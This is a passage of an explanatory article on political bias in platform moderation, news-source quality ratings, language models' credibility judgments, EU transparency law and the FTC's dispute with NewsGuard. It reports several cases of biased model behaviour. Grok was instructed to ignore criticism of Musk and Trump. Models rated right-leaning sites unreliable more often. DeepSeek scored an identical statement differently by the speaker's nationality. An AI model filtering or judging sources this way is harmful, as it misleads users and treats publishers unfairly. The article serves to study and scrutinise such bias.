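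JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had attributed such disparities to political bias, according to Reason. The study shows that the disparities could arise without bias. It doesn't show that Twitter was unbiased, because it compared what people shared with whether Twitter suspended them, and Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons. Suspension is also much harsher than demotion. David Rand, a co-author, adds that the users studied don't represent Americans in general and that the data come from one period.

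### One threshold, unequal penalties

Suppose a platform scores every account from 0 to 100 for the quality of the news it shares, and demotes accounts that score below 50. Scores in two groups, A and B, each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Group A averages 70 and group B averages 65.

| Threshold | Demoted per 100,000 accounts in group A | Demoted per 100,000 accounts in group B | Ratio |
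|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,275 | 6,681 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 135 | 621 | 4.6 |

The groups' scores overlap so much that a random account from group B would outscore a random account from group A 36% of the time. Group B still gets almost three times as many penalties. Lowering the threshold to 40 spares more than nine in ten of the demoted accounts but increases the ratio, because a small difference in averages has the largest proportional effect at the extremes. A platform that penalizes only the worst offenders may therefore have the most unequal penalty rates.

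Now suppose both groups share equally good news, but the raters mark down group B's favorite sites enough to lower the group's average from 70 to 65. The table would be the same. We can't tell from unequal penalties alone whether the raters were fair, so we need separate evidence.

### Raters, topics and rules

Community Notes on X provide some evidence on political bias, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample, so the difference was not simply due to Republicans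 posting more.

The researchers inferred each user's party mainly from the accounts the user followed. When they use only one of their two methods for inferring party, the ratio falls to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method, so its size is less certain than its direction.

A more serious problem is that a note can correct a post only if somebody writes it. If most note writers were Democrats, they might catch a larger share of Republicans' false posts than of Democrats'. Renault and colleagues reply that a surplus of Democratic writers should produce many partisan notes that fail the cross-party test, which would narrow the gap among helpful notes, but the gap widened. This is better evidence against the notes being unfair than against people having searched one side's posts more thoroughly.

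The choice of topics can also affect how penalties divide between the parties. Republicans wrote 81.9% of the posts with helpful notes about health but 63.7% of those about the economy. A platform that acted only on the health posts would penalize 4.5 Republican posts for each Democratic one, compared with about 1.8 if it acted only on the economic posts. It could apply either rule evenly, and people could still fairly ask why it chose that topic. But Republicans wrote the majority of these posts on every topic in the data, so the choice of topic can't explain the whole gap.

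A rule can also favor one political side even when a company enforces it neutrally. A ban on fabricated stories, for example, doesn't cover accurate articles that omit half the facts, and the two sides may differ in how much they rely on fabrication and omission. To defend itself against a charge of bias, the company therefore has to justify its choice of rules as well as enforce them neutrally.

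### How far source rating lists agree

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between them ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. They then combined the ratings into the single score that Yang later used to study AI search. Some example scores are below, on a scale from 0 to 1.

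| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

All three lists rate *The New York Times* well above Breitbart. But Media Bias/Fact Check rates Common Dreams, a progressive site, clearly above Fox News, while the fact-checkers rate it far below. The lists differ more on the partisan sites in the middle, which people argue over most, than on the extremes.

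A cutoff makes these disagreements matter more. NewsGuard's passing score is equivalent to 0.60 on this scale, a cutoff that would fail 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes Media rated. Some of the difference comes from which sites each list includes, since a third of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were in a "fake news" category. But the *Chicago Tribune* would also fail on the fact-checkers' scores. At Yang's cutoff of 0.5 for the combined score, an assistant that excluded every site below the line would keep Fox News and exclude Raw Story, a left-leaning site, although their scores differ by only 0.07.

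Agreement among the raters does not prove that they are right, either. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all the lists would remain in the combined score. The balanced lay ratings in the *Nature* study are a useful check, but they cover only 60 sites. A better check would have people of different politics judge the accuracy of articles from many more sites, with the publishers' names removed.

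### How language models rate sources

A model may also treat some sources as more credible than others, whether or not a developer gives it a list. In an earlier study, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Filippo Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 websites from their addresses alone.

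On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, their ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average but with the combined expert ratings at only 0.50. If the experts are roughly right, the models share many mistakes, and a developer who checks one model against another will miss them. In one simple mistake, five models took aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

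All nine models' ratings had a liberal bias by default. Instructing a model to identify as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings toward that side's outlets.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models text from the homepages of 2,302 news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it considers reliable, and they wrongly called right-leaning sites unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The study used NewsGuard's ratings as the standard, so if those ratings are unfair to conservatives, the models were even less fair.

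The models may have been reacting to style. "Trump" and "Biden" were both among the words they most often picked out to explain why a site was unreliable, so they may treat heavy political coverage as a sign of unreliability. If right-leaning homepages had more of it, the models would rate them lower even without any preference about policy, and the effect on publishers would be the same.

Models seem to do better with famous outlets. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) tested three models on 27 American and 20 German outlets and found that the models' ratings consistently agreed closely with experts' ratings. For the American outlets, the models' ratings were closest to those of people on the center-left, while the German results were more mixed. The expert ratings may have been in the models' training data, and one model named rating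 organizations in 1.8% of its explanations.

In all three studies, researchers asked models for a rating. An assistant choosing among search results never has to produce one, and none of the studies tested whether a model's ratings predict which sources it cites.

A more direct test is to show a model the same text under different names. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics and then rate how far they agreed with them. Average agreement was over 90% when no author was given. It fell in all four models when the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China". The largest overall drop was about six percentage points, in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that model's agreement with statements on international politics fell by 24 points.

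In one case, DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The score reflected whether the opinion suited the speaker rather than whether the argument was good.

Germani and Spitale varied nationalities and the names of AI models, and their results show that a name can change a model's response to identical text. They did not test news outlets or parties, so their results don't show that a model would rate an article as less trustworthy if it came from Fox News.

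### Is a left-leaning mix of citations biased?

In Yang's citation data, Perplexity's models cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, Google's 33 times as often and OpenAI's 48 times as often. An even split is hard to defend as the standard for judging these ratios.

Suppose a search finds 300 relevant articles from left-leaning outlets and 100 from right-leaning ones. Readers who don't know the publishers judge 80% of the left-leaning articles and 60% of the right-leaning ones to be accurate. That leaves 240 accurate left-leaning articles and 60 accurate right-leaning ones, so an assistant that chose among them at random would cite four left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. To cite both groups equally, it would have to cite each accurate right-leaning article four times as often as each accurate left-leaning one.

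A ratio of 20 or 48 would need a much more lopsided supply of articles. The supply may be that lopsided, because Yang's score puts many large newspapers in the center, which may leave few right-leaning outlets that cover an ordinary news event in detail. Or the models may be leaving out good articles. Nobody has measured the supply, so the ratios are a reason to investigate but don't establish bias.

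The right mix of sources also depends on the question. Someone who asks whether a vaccine causes a disease needs the best evidence, whatever the politics of the outlets that report it. Someone who asks why people disagree about immigration needs good accounts of the main positions, and an assistant that took nearly all of those accounts from left-leaning outlets would probably explain the positions badly.

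A fairer test would compare how often the assistant cites right- and left-leaning articles about the same event, using only articles that the search returned and that blinded readers rated equally accurate. If the assistant cited one side's articles less often, the supply of articles could not explain the difference.

### What people suspect

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 83% of American adults thought it likely that social media sites intentionally censor political views they find objectionable, up from 73% in 2020. The figure rose from 90% to 93% among Republicans and from 59% to 74% among Democrats, narrowing the partisan gap from 31 points to 19. Elon Musk bought Twitter between the two surveys, which may be one reason for the rise among Democrats.

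Fewer people think it has happened to them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, reported in 2022 that nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had secretly limited their visibility in the previous year. Republicans were overrepresented among them. These users may be right, but a post can also get few views because few people like it. Unless the platform notifies the author, they can't tell which happened.

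AI models have a similar reputation. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) cites research finding that many users perceive language models as left-leaning. A developer who filters sources in secret will therefore probably get little benefit of the doubt, though this perception doesn't show that an assistant's sources are biased.

### Who decides, and whether people agree

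A better decision process might reduce this distrust. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested four: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that people strongly disagreed about, along with invented decisions, chosen at random, to keep or remove them. Each participant saw one decision attributed to each process.

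Participants then answered five questions about each process, such as whether they trusted it and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers gave a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. They also scored 1.0 point higher than contractors, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect. The score was about 7.4 points higher when people strongly agreed than when they strongly disagreed. One step toward agreement on the five-point scale raised the score by 1.9 points, about as much as replacing an algorithm with a panel of experts.

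Participants' comments help explain the rankings. About half (51%) named the algorithm the most impartial process, but 34% named it the least trustworthy, often because they thought it lacked human understanding. Many worried that jurors would apply their own beliefs. Those who preferred experts were more impressed by their training and knowledge than by their independence from Facebook, even though the researchers had told participants little about who the experts were. Few cited independence, which is a common justification for outside boards.

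The experiment was small, and Pan and colleagues chose posts that divided people, so agreement with a decision could have a larger effect on how people judged the process. It also concerned decisions to keep or remove a post. People who see a removed post can decide whether they agree with its removal, but an assistant's users rarely see the pages it left out and may judge the process mostly by whether they like the answer.

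Process can still matter. The participants were bystanders, and someone whose own post or site lost its audience may care much more about getting a reason and a chance to reply. A good process can also correct errors, whatever people think of it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act legally requires notice and appeal. Under Article 17, a hosting service must give users a statement of reasons when it restricts the visibility of their content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The article explicitly covers demotion, and it also applies to demonetization. The statement must include the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, the rule involved, any use of automation, and the ways to contest it.

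Users of all but the smallest online platforms have at least six months to complain to the company, free of charge, and the company may not decide the complaint using software alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions are not binding.

The duty to explain has a large gap. A platform must give a reason when it demotes a post for breaking a rule, but not when it ranks the post lower because its system predicts that few people will like it. A company that adds a quality signal to its general ranking formula could therefore argue that it has not penalized anybody, and the user would find it hard to prove otherwise.

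A court case shows how the law works when a user discovers a restriction. In October 2023, X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find in search without telling him. He had recently criticized a European Commission proposal on detecting child abuse material, and X's automated system had apparently reacted to a post on that subject. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to explain the restriction properly and by answering his inquiries with generic replies. Mekić found out partly because other people told him they couldn't find his account, so someone with fewer followers might never have learned of the restriction in order to challenge it.

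These rights apply poorly to AI assistants. Article 17 protects people who post content on a service, and a newspaper does not post anything on an assistant that searches its website. The Act's definition of a search engine fits assistants better, because it covers services that search, in principle, all websites and return results "in any format". OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months ending in September 2025, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a search engine as very large. A designated service must assess risks to free expression and media pluralism, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, but designation does not entitle a publisher to learn why an assistant passed over its article.

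A duty to explain every omission would also be impractical. An assistant that answers a million questions a day, finds 20 pages for each and cites five would have to give 15 million explanations a day, mostly just that another page was more relevant. Notifying publishers of standing rules is more realistic. A developer could tell a publisher whether its site is on a blocklist or below a quality cutoff, which rating put it there and how to appeal. A public service with a strict allowlist could publish the list, its criteria and a way to apply for inclusion.

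### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, by contrast, the main legal fight over source ratings is a government investigation of a company that rates publishers. In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts "to censor the speech of conservative and independent media", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records about NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, but the FTC kept asking for more.

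The FTC also acted against the use of ratings in advertising. When the advertising company Omnicom wanted to buy a rival, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion, the FTC required it to stop denying advertising to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual advertiser expressly asked it to. The FTC (2025) alleges that agencies coordinated their decisions not to advertise on certain sites, which could reduce those publishers' revenue. NewsGuard says the order effectively bars Omnicom from using its ratings.

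NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism in violation of the First Amendment. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that it is not the government's role to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". NewsGuard also says that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticized or sued it over low ratings.

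In April the FTC withdrew its demand for records after settling with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. It said it no longer needed to investigate NewsGuard. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the companies agreed not to collude in using NewsGuard or other ratings firms to control where they buy ads. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the settlement covers more than viewpoint and also prevents the companies from directing money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks for it.

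A federal judge then refused to block the FTC's actions while the lawsuit continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and argued in June that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden on it, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The appeals court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer, apparently in early October, about the kind of harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

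The same court, the D.C. Circuit, had sided against the FTC at an early stage of a similar case, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), when it refused to suspend an order blocking the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. Unlike in that case, the FTC has dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, so NewsGuard's claim of continuing harm now rests largely on the restrictions on advertising companies.

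Each side has a reasonable point. If a few agencies place much of the country's advertising and all use the same list, one rating company's mistake could cost a publisher income almost everywhere. Such coordination is a legitimate concern for a competition agency. But the FTC's terms single out judgments about accuracy and ethics, and its chairman had publicly complained about NewsGuard's treatment of conservatives before the investigation began. The case is about the government's conduct, so no ruling would establish whether NewsGuard's ratings are biased.

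### Who should choose an assistant's sources

Somebody has to decide what counts as a good source, and developers are well placed to do it. They can see which pages the search returned and which the model used, test a change before releasing it, and react within hours when a network of fake local newspapers appears. They also have a business reason to avoid embarrassing answers, but customers can punish only the choices they notice. Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump became known only because a user asked for its prompt. A developer's mistake or preference also affects all of the product's users at once.

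Letting users set their own filters would avoid some of this. People who distrust NewsGuard could choose another list or none. If agreement with the outcome matters as much as the experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests, a filter people chose should also cause less resentment than one a company imposed. The FTC's settlements similarly still let an ad agency apply ratings for an advertiser that asks for them.

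Some people, however, would use such a filter to avoid being corrected. The models that Yang and Menczer tested readily judged sources along partisan lines when instructed to, so an assistant could give partisans well-cited answers drawn entirely from outlets that share their politics. Many other users would never open the settings, so the developer's default would still determine what they read.

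Independent auditors could address the secrecy if they had access to an assistant's queries, search results and citations. They could check whether equally accurate articles are equally likely to be cited, and swap publishers' names to see whether the answer changes. They could also hear publishers' appeals, which companies have little incentive to handle well. Because the public prefers expert panels to algorithms, it might accept the auditors' judgments more readily than a company's word.

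The NewsGuard dispute shows the danger of giving that job to a government. An official who can order an assistant to treat outlets fairly can also define fairness as citing the official's allies more often. Auditors who can only publish their findings are much harder to misuse, but a company could ignore them, just as a platform can ignore the outside bodies that hear disputes under the Digital Services Act.
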